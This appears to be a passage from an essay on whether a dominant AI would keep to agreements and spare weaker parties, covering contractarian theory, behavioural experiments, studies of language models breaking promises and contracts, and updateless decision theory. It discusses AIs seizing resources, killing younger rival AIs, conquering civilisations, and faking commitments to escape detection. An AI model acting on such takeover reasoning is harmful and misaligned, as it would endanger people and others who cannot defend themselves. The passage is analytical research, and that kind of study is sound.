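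AIs may be able to read each other better than people can, for instance by inspecting each other's code or behaviour. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies whether signals of similarity can lead large language models (LLMs) to cooperate. It measures similarity partly by how often two models give the same answer to questions about decision theory, including whether copies of one agent should cooperate with each other. Two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. But agreement on a questionnaire is much weaker evidence than Gauthier needs, because a model could give cooperative answers and still cheat.

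### Keeping the disposition after winning

Gauthier's calculation explains why an AI might want to be a constrained maximiser while others are still deciding whether to deal with it. It is less clear that the AI should remain one once it is dominant. Derek Parfit's hitchhiker would like to be the sort of person who pays, but gains nothing by paying after the ride. Parfit argued that it can be rational to give yourself a disposition that makes you act irrationally. On this view, having benefited from being trustworthy is no reason to keep your word now. Gauthier replied that if it is rational to choose a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

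Gauthier later narrowed this claim. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that an agent should carry out a commitment only if making and keeping it leaves the agent better off than never having made it. The hitchhiker passes this test, since he would have died in the desert if he had not committed himself to paying. An AI that promised to respect boundaries and then turned out to be the strongest seems to fail it, because without the promise it would still be the strongest and could take everything. The promise was a good bet when the AI made it, but the test depends on the actual outcome, and the promise benefits the AI only if it turns out to be weak.

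The exception would be an AI that owes its strength to the promise. If others let it grow, traded with it or held back from attacking it because they trusted its promise, it is in the hitchhiker's position and should keep its promise. This could cover an AI that gained power with the help of weaker parties, but not the two AIs in distant star systems, which never helped each other.

### Parties with nothing to offer

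Gauthier's argument also gives no reason to make an agreement with someone who has nothing to offer. In his theory, people bargain over the cooperative surplus, which is what they can produce together beyond what they would have separately. Each can claim no more than the part he helps to produce. They then choose the division that minimizes the largest concession anyone makes, measured as a proportion of that person's claim. Someone who adds nothing to the surplus has no claim, so he gets nothing.

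The formula above gives the same result. Suppose one party is so strong that it can get 0.6 without cooperation, while mutual cooperation is still worth two thirds. If half the population are constrained maximisers, p must now be more than 15 times q, compared with 3 times before. Even if everyone else is a constrained maximiser, it must be more than 6 times q, compared with 2. Once the strong party can get more than two thirds on its own, no amount of detection makes the constrained disposition worthwhile. (This is only a rough guide, because Gauthier's two parties have the same payoffs.)

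Gauthier did try to protect the weak from one kind of exploitation. He argued against Buchanan that bargaining should not start from the natural distribution, because that includes what people took in raids. He imagined masters who, to save the cost of whips and guards, free their slaves on the condition that they go on serving. The freed slaves have no reason to keep this agreement once the whips are gone. So he removed from the starting point anything people had gained by making others worse off. He adapted this condition from John Locke's limit on acquiring property. It is close to boundary respect because it rules out profiting by seizing what others hold.

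But people accept Gauthier's condition because they want others to cooperate with them. A party that expects no benefit from cooperation has no reason to accept it, and Gauthier acknowledged this, writing that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". A weak party could still be protected if it might have something to offer later, or if potential partners with something to offer refuse to deal with anyone who robs the weak. Either protection lasts only while the strong party needs someone's cooperation.

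### Binmore: agreements that enforce themselves

The economist Ken Binmore drew a stricter conclusion. Because nobody outside a society enforces its social contract, he counted an agreement only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that each party does best by keeping it after the veil lifts, provided the others keep it too. Binmore distinguished the game of life, in which people deal with each other repeatedly, from the game of morals, in which they imagine themselves behind the veil. The game of life has many equilibria, because someone who cheats today can lose tomorrow's cooperation. In a passage that Faillo and colleagues quote, Binmore calls the game of morals a mere "coordination device" for picking one of them. Imagining the veil helps people settle on a fair one.

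In Binmore's game, Adam has a stronger position than Eve. Suppose they can produce 10 units a year together, and that without cooperation Adam would get 4 and Eve 1. Any division that gives Adam at least 4 and Eve at least 1 can then be an equilibrium. Behind the veil, neither knows who will be Adam, so they look for a division that would still be an equilibrium if they swapped places. Such a division must give both at least 4, and the impartial choice is 5 each. If Adam could get 6 without cooperating, however, both would need at least 6 out of 10, and no division would qualify. A dominant party can get almost everything by itself, so no division would qualify in its case either.

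Binmore argued that if some outside power enforced whatever people agreed to behind the veil, they would choose as Harsanyi said. Without such a power, they would choose something closer to Rawls's proposal, because a person who drew the worse position in an unequal bargain could always ask to renegotiate. In Binmore's framework, then, what an AI would choose behind the veil depends on what would hold it to its choice.

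Faillo and colleagues raise two difficulties for Binmore. The first is that some dealings happen only once, so there is no later cooperation to lose. Conquest can turn any relationship into one of these, because a party that no longer exists cannot retaliate. The second is that each party will do its part only if it believes the others will, and reaching an agreement does not logically imply this belief. They say that whether agreements behind a veil make people expect each other to comply is mainly an empirical question.

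### The exclusion game

*Conformity, Reciprocity and the Sense of Justice* (Sacconi and Faillo, 2008) studied whether people comply with a non-binding impartial agreement. The later experiment by Faillo and colleagues uses the same exclusion game. Four players share 60 tokens, each worth €0.50. Three of them, the A players, separately ask for 15, 18 or 20 tokens for themselves. The fourth, player B, has no say and gets what is left, which is 15 tokens if all three ask for 15 and nothing if all three ask for 20.

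In the baseline version, people learned their roles and played. In the agreement version, they first voted on a rule without knowing which of them would be B. The options were 15 for everyone, 18 for each A player and 6 for B, or 20 for each A player and nothing for B. They voted anonymously and had to agree unanimously within ten rounds or leave with only a €3 attendance fee. The computer then assigned the roles. The A players could follow or ignore the rule, and nobody could punish them.

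All 69 groups that voted reached an agreement, and 63 chose equal shares. In the baseline, about 74% of A players asked for 20 tokens and fewer than 5% asked for 15. After an agreement, 37% asked for 20 and 46% asked for 15. So voting behind the veil made many more people leave something for the powerless player, but only about half of the A players followed the rule their group had chosen.

Two further versions moved one A player from each group into another group after the vote. About 39% of A players complied when the established members did not know which rule the newcomer's old group had chosen, and 44% when they did know. Faillo and colleagues conclude that whether two people took part in the same agreement matters more than whether they have accepted the same rule. The differences between these percentages are modest, and the conclusion rests mainly on what the players expected each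 other to do.

Faillo and colleagues had asked the players for these expectations and paid them for accurate guesses. After an agreement, players were much less likely to expect the others to ask for 20 tokens. Once the researchers took these expectations into account, the agreement had no significant further effect on what people asked for. When a player's prediction of what the others would do conflicted with his belief about what they thought was right, he followed his prediction.

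A model by Gianluca Grimalda and Sacconi accounts for this pattern. A player's utility is

V = U + λ × F,

where U is his material payoff, λ is how much he cares about conforming to the agreed principle, and F measures conformity on both sides. F is 1 if he conforms and expects the others to, and 0 if he breaks the rule completely or expects them to do so. Sacconi, Faillo and Ottone (2011), in *Contractarian Compliance and the 'Sense of Justice'*, present a behavioural model of conformity as a way to capture Rawls's idea. In the exclusion game, an A player who trusts the others keeps to equal shares if λ is worth more to him than the 5 extra tokens, or €2.50.

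The comparison could come out very differently for a dominant AI, because the gain from breaking the rule might be a star system, and λ would have to be correspondingly large. We also have no evidence that an AI would have a λ above zero. The players who complied did so because they expected other strong players to comply, but a single strong party has no peers whose compliance it could match. The weak party may expect it to comply but cannot comply in return.

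The design also doesn't show how much of the effect came from the veil. The baseline players made no agreement, and no group agreed on a rule after learning their roles, so some of the difference might come from making any agreement, or from having discussed an equal division just before playing. The experimenters also gave the players their tokens, and people may be more willing to share a gift than something they made. Degli Antoni, Faillo and colleagues (2016), in *Distributive Justice with Production and the Social Contract*, therefore studied agreements behind a veil about money that the players had produced. Taking part in the agreement again made people more likely to comply.

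### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five online studies with 2,508 people in total. Participants played a tree-harvesting game in groups of four, on fields that ranged from very poor to very rich, with an AI assistant that could help some of them. They chose one of two principles for the assistant, either to collect as many trees as possible by helping the players in the rich fields, or to help those who were worst off. Some participants chose before they knew which field they would get, and others chose after.

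In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high for people behind the veil as for people who knew their field. The next three studies also found an effect, with odds between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. The fifth, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", found no significant effect. Attitudes to risk explained little of people's choices behind the veil (about 6.5% of the variation in the first study), while whether they mentioned fairness explained about 51%. This is evidence that people behind the veil don't choose purely out of aversion to risk.

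After the harvest, the experimenters gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle he would choose for another round. They were most interested in people who had benefited from their first choice but would lose by repeating it. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off stuck to that principle when they moved to a rich field, compared with 30% of those who had known their field when they first chose. People who had chosen to maximise the harvest and then moved to a poor field mostly abandoned their principle, and the veil made little difference to them (29% stuck to it, against 33%).

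The 66% figure describes people who became strong and still favoured the weak, but the veil may have done more to separate fair-minded people from self-interested ones than to bind anyone to an earlier decision. The two groups had made their first choice for different reasons. Someone who knew he was in a poor field and chose to help the worst-off may only have wanted the help. Someone who chose the same principle behind the veil is more likely to have cared about fairness, and Weidinger and colleagues found that people who mentioned fairness were more likely to stick to their choice.

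The participants also gave up very little. The second choice was hypothetical, and the largest bonus for the harvest was £1.50. The three other group members were computer programs. Participants in the fourth study were told this, while those in the other studies believed the members were human. People in the fourth study still favoured the worst-off more often behind the veil, but they were not significantly more likely to stick to their choice afterwards. That study had only 253 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect. If people are in fact less faithful to principles when machines benefit, that would matter for an AI deciding whether to keep to principles that benefit people.

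The decision was about who should get extra help, and the assistant took nothing from anyone. The exclusion game is closer to a case of respecting boundaries, because the A players' extra tokens come out of B's share, although B doesn't own that share before the division.

### Language models

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have asked language models to choose a rule before learning which side is strong and then to apply it. Researchers have tested the two halves separately.

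*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) used groups of AI agents to repeat an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, in which groups of five students agreed on a principle for dividing income before they knew which income class they would be in. In the original, 23 of 34 groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Among the groups of AI agents, 29 of 33 chose the same principle, but this result depended on the model and the language. When the agents ran on Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the lowest income instead, compared with 4 of 33 for American models. When the agents' role descriptions were in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English.

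The agents in this experiment could not break their agreement, because the chosen principle determined the payoffs. The payoffs were also only symbolic. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, proposes that a language model may be closer to Rawls's imagined chooser than any human is, since it has no class, race or wealth and loses nothing when taxes rise. He also warns that a model might only be repeating the universalistic language its training rewarded. Either way, we can learn little from a model with nothing at stake about an AI that could gain a great deal by breaking its agreement.

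There is more evidence on whether models do what they say they will. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six well-known games for ten rounds. Each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6. How often they broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke its word in one game but did so 61.9% of the time in another, while Llama's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games with the most broken promises, the private plan described the breach beforehand more than 90% of the time.

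Some of these breaches hurt no one. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, the Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then nearly always ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. Some models also learned to be more honest. Claude broke its word every time in the first round of that game, but only 6% of the time in the second, after it had seen the results. Binmore's repeated games would encourage this kind of learning, but a party that can win everything in the first round has no later rounds to learn from.

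The announcements in these games were cheap talk, meaning that agents could make them freely and were not bound by them. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested actual contracts. Two agents, a customer and a supplier, negotiated a contract in ordinary language and then traded under it for several simulated weeks, with changing prices and spoiled goods. Depending on the setting, the agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of runs, and about as often when the contract was easy to fulfil. Both agents knew their roles before they negotiated, so they were not behind a veil of ignorance.

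Sajja and colleagues compare the models with three ideal agents: one that always complies, one that exploits the first, and one that complies until it sees the other party break the contract and then defends itself. The third agent resembles Gauthier's constrained maximiser, except that it waits for a breach instead of judging the other's disposition in advance. Waiting protects a supplier who has lost one payment, but it doesn't help a weak party that loses everything in the first breach.

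Breaches became much rarer, at 2.8% to 13.1%, when the researchers told the agents not to break the contract or described institutions that gave them an incentive to keep it. The agents earned significantly less as a result. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) instead enforces contracts directly, using a program or a judge model to apply the terms that the agents negotiated. In some versions, an agent that cannot hand over what it promised immediately scores zero. All these methods rely on someone who can write the agents' instructions or set their scores, and no one would have that power over a dominant party.

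## 2009 to 2012: updateless decision theory and the case for sparing the weak

Gauthier's later test releases an AI from its promise if the promise turned out not to help it, so an AI that finds itself the strongest is free to take what others hold. Under updateless decision theory, which came out of discussions on LessWrong in 2009, a rational agent instead acts on the policy that looked best before it learned its position, even if it never promised anything and even if the policy has since turned out badly for it. The agent needs no enforcer or sense of justice to keep to the policy, because that is how it makes decisions.

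### Paying after the ride

A simple case is Parfit's hitchhiker, who has nothing to gain by paying his driver once he is safe in town. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a wiki page, quotes a version that Yudkowsky posted in 2009, in which the driver and the traveller are both perfectly selfish and the driver is very good at reading faces. Their selfishness rules out gratitude as the traveller's reason for paying. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) specify that the driver wants $1,000 on arrival, that dying in the desert would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000, and that the driver can detect a lie with 99% accuracy.

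A traveller who follows causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes, so he will not pay once he is in town, where paying would cause him only a loss. A traveller who follows evidential decision theory will not pay either, because he already knows he is safe, and learning that he had paid would only be bad news. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there.

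We can compare the two policies from the desert. A traveller who would pay has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance that the driver misjudges him and leaves him to die, so his expected loss is

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

A traveller who would refuse survives only if the driver misjudges him, so his expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Paying is the better policy if the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

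*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes two ways of reasoning that lead an agent to pay in town. A timeless agent, the kind Yudkowsky had proposed, reasons that if its way of deciding led it to refuse, the driver would have foreseen this and it would now be dead. An updateless agent works out which policy is best overall and pays because that policy includes paying in town. Both agents reach the same answer here, but a dominant AI's situation is different.

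### Paying for a benefit that never comes

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which sets out the coin-toss problem described earlier, the agent who pays gets nothing in return, unlike the hitchhiker. Omega, a trustworthy predictor, asks for $100 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on tails.

Nesov ruled out several explanations for why the agent might pay. The offer happens only once, so the agent isn't building a reputation with Omega. The coin would have landed the same way in almost every branch of a quantum multiverse, so the agent isn't paying to benefit another copy of itself. The agent also had no warning, so it couldn't have made paying cheaper than refusing by signing a contract with a third party to lose $1,000 if it refused Omega.

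With these payoffs, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that agents following the two standard theories would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss, but would refuse when Omega asks.

Timeless reasoning doesn't help in this case, because nothing bad has happened to the agent in the world it is in if it refuses. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an updateful timeless agent does well when its payoff depends only on what it does in the situations it meets, while an updateless agent also does well when its payoff depends on what it would have done in situations it never meets. The fate of a weak AI may depend on what it would have done if it had been strong, so the argument for sparing the weak needs the updateless version.

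Nesov's readers disagreed about whether to pay. One argued that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays when asked should pay when asked. Another replied that the odds were no longer even, because the coin had already landed.

A third reader imagined No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If No-mega is as likely as Omega, refusing is the better policy. A later reader showed how to compare the two policies. With Nesov's payoffs, paying is worth $4,950 if the agent meets Omega, and refusing is worth $10,000 if it meets No-mega. Paying is therefore better as long as the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. In the same way, an AI has less reason to spare the weak if it thinks some stronger parties would punish it for doing so. The better policy depends on the agent's prior, and writers still dispute which prior it should use.

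### Wei Dai's proposal

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) turned these verdicts into a general rule. Dai imagined an AI as a decision algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output. He treated the universe as a program that runs S at various points. The AI's choice of output for X determines what happens wherever the program runs S or a logically equivalent algorithm on X, because equivalent algorithms return the same output for the same input.

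An ordinary agent that sees a coin land heads sets the probability of tails to zero, but Dai's algorithm still counts the tails case. In his version of the mugging, the AI starts with $100 and Omega asks for it on heads. If the AI's output for "heads" is to pay, it ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If its output is to refuse, it ends with $100 either way. The tails case matters because Omega's prediction depends on the AI's output for "heads", so the AI should pay as long as Omega predicts correctly more than 50.5% of the time.

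When nothing elsewhere depends on the AI's output, the rule gives the same answers as ordinary updating. Dai's example was an urn with five red and five white balls. The AI draws them one by one and earns a score for how well it predicts each colour. Its best policy is to set the probability of red to the proportion of red balls left, so if the first ball is red, it should give the next ball a 4/9 chance of being red. An updateless AI can therefore learn how strong it is and use this knowledge in everything it does, but it still takes into account the cases in which it would have been weak.

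Dai left a large gap in the theory by not explaining how the AI's "mathematical intuition" would work. The AI needs this intuition to estimate how its output affects the other programs, and would have to use it to find out whether a distant AI's choice depends on its own.

He also changed the proposal within months. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both versions. In the first, the algorithm receives an input and looks for the best output for that input. In the second, it considers every function f from inputs to outputs and calculates

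EU(f) = the sum over histories E of M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability that the world would follow history E if the algorithm implemented f, and U(E) is how good that history is. It picks the function with the highest value and returns whatever output this function assigns to the input it received.

Dai later explained, in a passage quoted in *UDT1.01*, that he had assumed choosing the best output for each input would produce the best overall function. This assumption can fail. Suppose two copies of an algorithm receive the numbers 1 and 2 and win only if they give different answers. A copy that looks for the best answer to 1 must guess what the other will answer to 2, but an algorithm that chooses the whole function chooses both answers at once.

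The calculation in the second version does not use the input, so an AI that learns it is dominant learns only which part of its policy to follow. An AI that really chooses this way will keep respecting boundaries if it would have chosen to do so from its prior.

### Whether this is rational

Critics of the theory can accept that an agent would want to be updateless and still deny that acting that way is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a problem that separates these two claims more sharply than the hitchhiker does. An agent sees two transparent boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other $1,000,000. A reliable predictor filled the second box only because it predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the first one behind. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006). According to one reader of Alexander's story, the book suggests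 that morality might be "precisely the best decision theory" once we take such cases into account.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent should leave the $1,000. They point out that agents who follow the standard theories would commit to leaving it if they had advance notice, and argue that if a commitment is rational, so is acting as though one had made it. They also say that an agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, whereas an agent that follows evidential decision theory would pay for a blindfold here. But they rely most on the argument that their agents end up richer.

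The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the rational choice is to take both boxes because it guarantees the agent $1,000 more. He accepts that almost everyone who leaves the $1,000 ends up with a million, while most of those who take both boxes get only $1,000, but he doesn't think this shows that leaving the money is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards people it expects to leave the money, whatever their way of thinking, and that anyone can be such a person.

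The dispute matters for boundary respect because a dominant AI is in the position of someone who can see that both boxes are full. If Schwarz is right, an AI that reasons correctly and knows it is dominant will take what the weak hold, although it might wish it had been a different kind of AI before it knew. Yudkowsky and Soares note that many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, even though the two problems have the same structure, and suggest that the hitchhiker's moral overtones may explain the difference. The feeling that a dominant AI ought to spare the weak may likewise come from morality instead of a view about rational choice.

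*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating the reason for paying as something outside decision theory, such as cooperating with one's past self, and claims that this gives the same results. But then an AI might be perfectly rational without caring about cooperating with its past self, just as the players in the exclusion game might not care about conforming to an agreement.

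An AI that starts with causal decision theory could still end up respecting boundaries. Yudkowsky and Soares note that such an agent would rewrite itself, if it could, to handle future problems differently. Before meeting any rivals, it might turn itself into an AI that spares the weak because it expects stronger AIs to read its code and treat it accordingly. It would have no such reason to bind itself if it could no longer influence the other AI's decision.

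### The older brother

Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, wrote *The Demiurge's Older Brother* around 2012 and reposted it in 2017. *"Counterfactual mugging" a.k.a. "charity"* (2018), a post on another blog, quotes his retelling of Nesov's problem, in which God asks for $5 and would have given $1,000,000 under other circumstances.

The story's AI, 9-tsiak, wakes in the centre of the galaxy more than two billion years ago. The universe is already 12.8 billion years old, so 9-tsiak thinks an older superintelligence almost certainly exists, and that even a few days' lead would make that rival unbeatable. The simulated Older Brother replies that it had the same fear when it woke, since only one superintelligence can be the oldest and it was very unlikely to be that one. Even the oldest AI therefore has a reason to make the bargain described earlier.

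Older Brother then also asks 9-tsiak to spare the biological civilisation that would one day build Older Brother, since it cannot pursue its values if it never exists. It threatens to destroy any superintelligence that has not made this commitment. 9-tsiak objects that beings who don't exist have no leverage, and that an AI which does exist has nothing to gain from carrying out the threat, because its makers have already survived. Older Brother cites Parfit's hitchhiker and says it will act as though its choices could determine whether it ever comes into existence. 9-tsiak agrees to leave the planets of such civilisations alone, send them no signals and hide any engineering that they might see in the sky.

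In the last scene, set on Earth in 2114, a man asks a human-built AI called the Demiurge why we have never seen any aliens. The Demiurge says it is responsible, though it has existed for only sixty years. Older AIs had spared Earth for the sake of the AI that humans might build.

### When sparing the weak is the better policy

The story doesn't include how likely an AI must be to end up weak for the bargain to be worth making, but we can work this out for two AIs by setting their combined holdings to 1.

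Let p be the AI's prior chance of being dominant and s the share held by whichever party is weaker. The AI's utility is u, with u(0) = 0 for losing everything and u(1) = 1 for having everything. If it is weak, let a be the chance that the stronger party spares it when its own policy is to respect boundaries, and b the chance when its policy is to take. The two policies are then worth

respecting: p × u(1 − s) + (1 − p) × a × u(s)

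taking: p × 1 + (1 − p) × b × u(s).

Write q for a − b, the difference that the AI's own policy makes to its chance of being left alone. Respecting boundaries is better if

(1 − p) × q × u(s) > p × [1 − u(1 − s)].

The left side is what the AI gains from the policy if it turns out to be weak, and the right side is what it loses from the policy if it turns out to be dominant. If q is zero, the left side is zero, and an AI that might be dominant should take from the weak.

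With linear utility, u(s) = s and the cost of sparing is also s, so the share cancels out and the condition becomes

p < q/(1 + q).

Since q is at most 1, a linear AI never chooses boundary respect if it thinks it is more likely than not to be dominant. If q is one half, it chooses boundary respect only if p is below one third.

Concave utility makes a large difference, especially when the weaker party holds little. If u is the square root, q is 1 and the weaker party holds a tenth of everything, a weak AI gains √0.1 ≈ 0.316 from being spared, while a dominant AI loses only 1 − √0.9 ≈ 0.051 by sparing the weaker party. Respect is better for any p up to 0.86. If the weaker party holds one millionth, respect is better for p up to about 0.9995. The table gives the highest p at which an AI would choose respect.

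| q | Linear utility, any share | Square root, weaker party holds half | Square root, a tenth | Square root, one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.9995 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.995 |

The last column makes the argument look stronger than it should, because the slope of the square root grows without limit near zero, making the first tiny amount of resources enormously valuable compared with the last. If a more ordinary concave function makes the first unit worth k times as much as the last, the condition when s is very small is approximately p < qk/(1 + qk). With q at 1 and k at 10, the AI would choose respect only if p were below about 0.91, however little the weaker party held. An AI that is 99% sure of being dominant would need k to be above 99.

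Whether the AI would spare a party also depends on that party's share. With square-root utility and q at 1, an AI that puts p at 0.9 would choose to spare a party that holds up to about 4.8% of the total. At a p of 0.99, the limit drops to about 0.04%. So a confident AI might commit itself to sparing a neighbour with one planet but not a serious rival. It would also have reason to prefer a rule that lets it take part of what a larger party holds, which boundary respect doesn't allow.

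### Early AIs and crowded universes

Eponymous, a reader of the story, noticed that p depends on when an AI wakes. An AI that appears early in the universe's history has good reason to think it is the oldest, so it has less to gain from the bargain. Eponymous expected AIs to settle on terms that gave older ones more, and thought the older AI would end up with the entire gain from the agreement as AIs became better at estimating their position and less averse to risk. Naclador, another reader, concluded that very early superintelligences would have little reason to commit themselves to anything. This is a serious problem for the story, because a very early AI is the one most able to harm others.

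Jules, another reader, doubted that age would matter so much. After a short period of explosive growth, an AI's power might grow only as fast as it could reach new star systems, so its location would matter more than a head start. If so, an early AI could be less sure of its advantage, which would lower p.

Older Brother's argument is no stronger for a linear AI when there are many AIs, even though each is then unlikely to be the oldest. Suppose a hundred AIs hold equal shares and each is equally likely to be the strongest. If they all follow the rule of respecting boundaries, each keeps its one share. Otherwise, the strongest eventually takes everything, so each AI has a 1% chance of getting all hundred shares, which is also worth one share to a linear AI. Adding more AIs lowers each one's chance of being strongest but increases the number of shares the strongest gets by the same factor.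 With square-root utility, the rule is worth √(1/100) = 0.1 to each AI, compared with only 0.01 without it.

This makes aphyer's objection about the paperclip AI quite general. When nothing is wasted and linear AIs agree on the odds, one AI's expected gain is another's expected loss. Suppose two AIs agree that the first has a 40% chance of being dominant and the second has a 60% chance. If the first would like the rule, the second would not. Both could want the rule only if each thought the other was more likely to be dominant.

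### Waste

Two linear AIs can both gain from the rule if taking destroys something. Suppose a dominant party loses a fraction w of what it seizes, through fighting or because the weaker party wrecks its own property. The condition for linear utility becomes

p < q/(q + 1 − w).

When q is 1, the limit rises from 0.50 to 0.53 if a tenth is lost, to 0.67 if half is lost, and to 0.91 if nine tenths are lost. A dominant party that would lose more by taking than it would gain has no reason to take, whatever p and q are.

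At that point the AI is responding to ordinary deterrence, as it would to a well-armed neighbour. A reader, moridinamael, suggested that a weak AI could keep firing fast projectiles at a stronger one's installations, so that defending an installation took more energy than building it. The stronger AI might then do better by giving the weak one "a slice of the pie". Another reader, EGI, replied that laser defences powered by part of a star might stop almost anything. We do not know which side would have the advantage, so w could be large or close to zero.

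The number can also be negative, as in the earlier three-party example, where the strong party could produce 130 units from a system that yielded only 100 to its owner. If a linear AI gains 30% on what it seizes and q is 1, it would choose respect only if p were below about 0.43.

### What makes q more than zero

The value of q depends on how many stronger parties are conditional partners, meaning parties that spare the weak only if the weak party would have spared them had their positions been reversed. A party that spares everyone contributes nothing to q, because it would spare the AI whatever the AI's policy was. The same is true of one that spares no one. If a fraction f of stronger parties are conditional partners, and each judges the AI's policy correctly with probability r, then

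q = f × (2r − 1).

A driver who is right 99% of the time has a q of 0.98. If only half of all stronger parties are conditional partners who judge as well as the driver, q is 0.49.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an AI's policy might affect a party it has never met. Two calculators on opposite sides of the universe will give the same answer to the same sum, though neither causes the other to do anything. Similarly, two species could independently discover the same theory of rational choice, and an agent from one species that follows the theory could treat its own decision as settling what a follower from the other would decide in the same circumstances. This requires one agent's decision to depend on the same reasoning as the other's, or on an accurate model of it. Similar habits aren't enough, just as painting one of two pink calculators green would not change the other.

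In the story, 9-tsiak estimates what older AIs will do by simulating one, Older Brother. The reader rahien.din pointed out that 9-tsiak builds the simulation from its own assumptions, so the conversation might only show it what was already in its programming. Real AIs with very different designs might never reach the same conclusion. If the objection is right, Older Brother's agreement is weak evidence that q is high.

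Other readers worried about detection. MartMart thought that the ability to break promises might be so useful that most AIs would have it. Eponymous expected a race between AIs that fake commitments and AIs that detect the fakes, and said that the story assumes the detectors win. Naclador thought proof was impossible, because we train neural networks instead of programming them and there is no source code to show. Another reader, rlms, doubted that future general AIs would be better versions of today's networks, but didn't expect their code to be transparent either. If detection is no better than chance, r is one half and q is zero.

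The condition derived above assumes that a dominant AI spares every weaker party. In *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, 9-tsiak promises something cheaper, to spare only AIs that have made the same promise. Suppose that weaker parties include conditional partners in the same proportion f. A conditional partner then pays the cost of sparing only when it judges that the weaker party qualifies, which happens with probability f × r + (1 − f) × (1 − r). The condition becomes

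(1 − p) × f × (2r − 1) × u(s) > p × [f × r + (1 − f) × (1 − r)] × [1 − u(1 − s)].

If detection is perfect, f cancels out and the condition becomes the original one with q = 1. Sparing conditionally is then worthwhile even if almost no one else does it, because the AI gives up nothing to those who would not spare it in return. With 99% accuracy, square-root utility, even odds of dominance and a weaker party that holds a tenth, sparing everyone is worthwhile only if at least about 17% of stronger parties are conditional partners, while sparing conditionally requires only about 0.2%.

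This lets the policy spread more easily than Gauthier's constrained maximisation, which did badly when few others had adopted it. But the policy protects fewer parties, because a weak party gets nothing if it would have taken everything or if the strong cannot read its policy.

### Killing younger rivals

A reader called suntzuanime proposed the opposite commitment, to kill every younger AI and every civilisation that might build one. If all AIs did this, any AI that had not been killed could conclude that it was the oldest.

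Chevron replied with a good practical objection, that an older AI might exist so far away that its expansion had not reached you yet. An updateless agent has another objection. Surviving is evidence of being the oldest, but the agent chooses its policy before taking this evidence into account. From the prior, universal killing gives everything to one AI and nothing to the rest. For an AI with linear utility, equal odds and no waste, suntzuanime's rule is therefore worth exactly as much as universal respect. With concave utility it is worth less, and the gap grows with the number of AIs.

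Although universal respect is better, a single AI may have no reason to adopt it. If every stronger AI kills without considering what its victim would have done, f is zero, and an AI that spares others only loses by it. Killing younger rivals is therefore also a stable rule. An AI would need some reason to believe that others are conditional partners, and neither the story nor updateless decision theory provides one without assuming that other AIs reason the same way.

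Loquat proposed a compromise in which an AI would make peace with the AIs it meets but conquer any civilisation that had not yet built one, which would prevent new competitors from appearing. Loquat called this the "market collusion" theory of AI. Unlike an established AI, a civilisation without one cannot retaliate or inspect another AI's policy. Its only protection is the AI it might have built, but by the time an AI can spare another civilisation, its own makers have already survived. Chevron compared this to Newcomb's problem when the money in the box is already visible. Only an AI that would still leave the $1,000 behind has this reason to spare other AIs' makers.

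Older Brother tries to add an ordinary incentive by threatening to destroy any AI that hasn't agreed to spare such civilisations. Loquat answered that carrying out the threat could be ruinous, since an AI that had been conquering young civilisations might have far more resources than the one punishing it. Another reader, deciusbrutus, thought no sane AI would let a rival expand if it knew the rival had bound itself to do this kind of harm.

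Seth raised a different problem with protecting AIs that do not exist yet. If an older AI interferes with a civilisation and changes its values, the civilisation will build a different AI, which will owe its existence to the interference. The argument for 9-tsiak leaving civilisations alone for the sake of one possible AI would then also be an argument for interfering for the sake of another. An AI that follows the argument has to decide which possible AIs to count, and it might reasonably choose them by how likely they are to become stronger than it and to care what it did. By that standard, a civilisation that is unlikely ever to build a powerful AI has little protection. Whether humans can make q greater than zero by some other means became a separate dispute after 2022.

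## From 2019: agents that learn of their dominance before they commit

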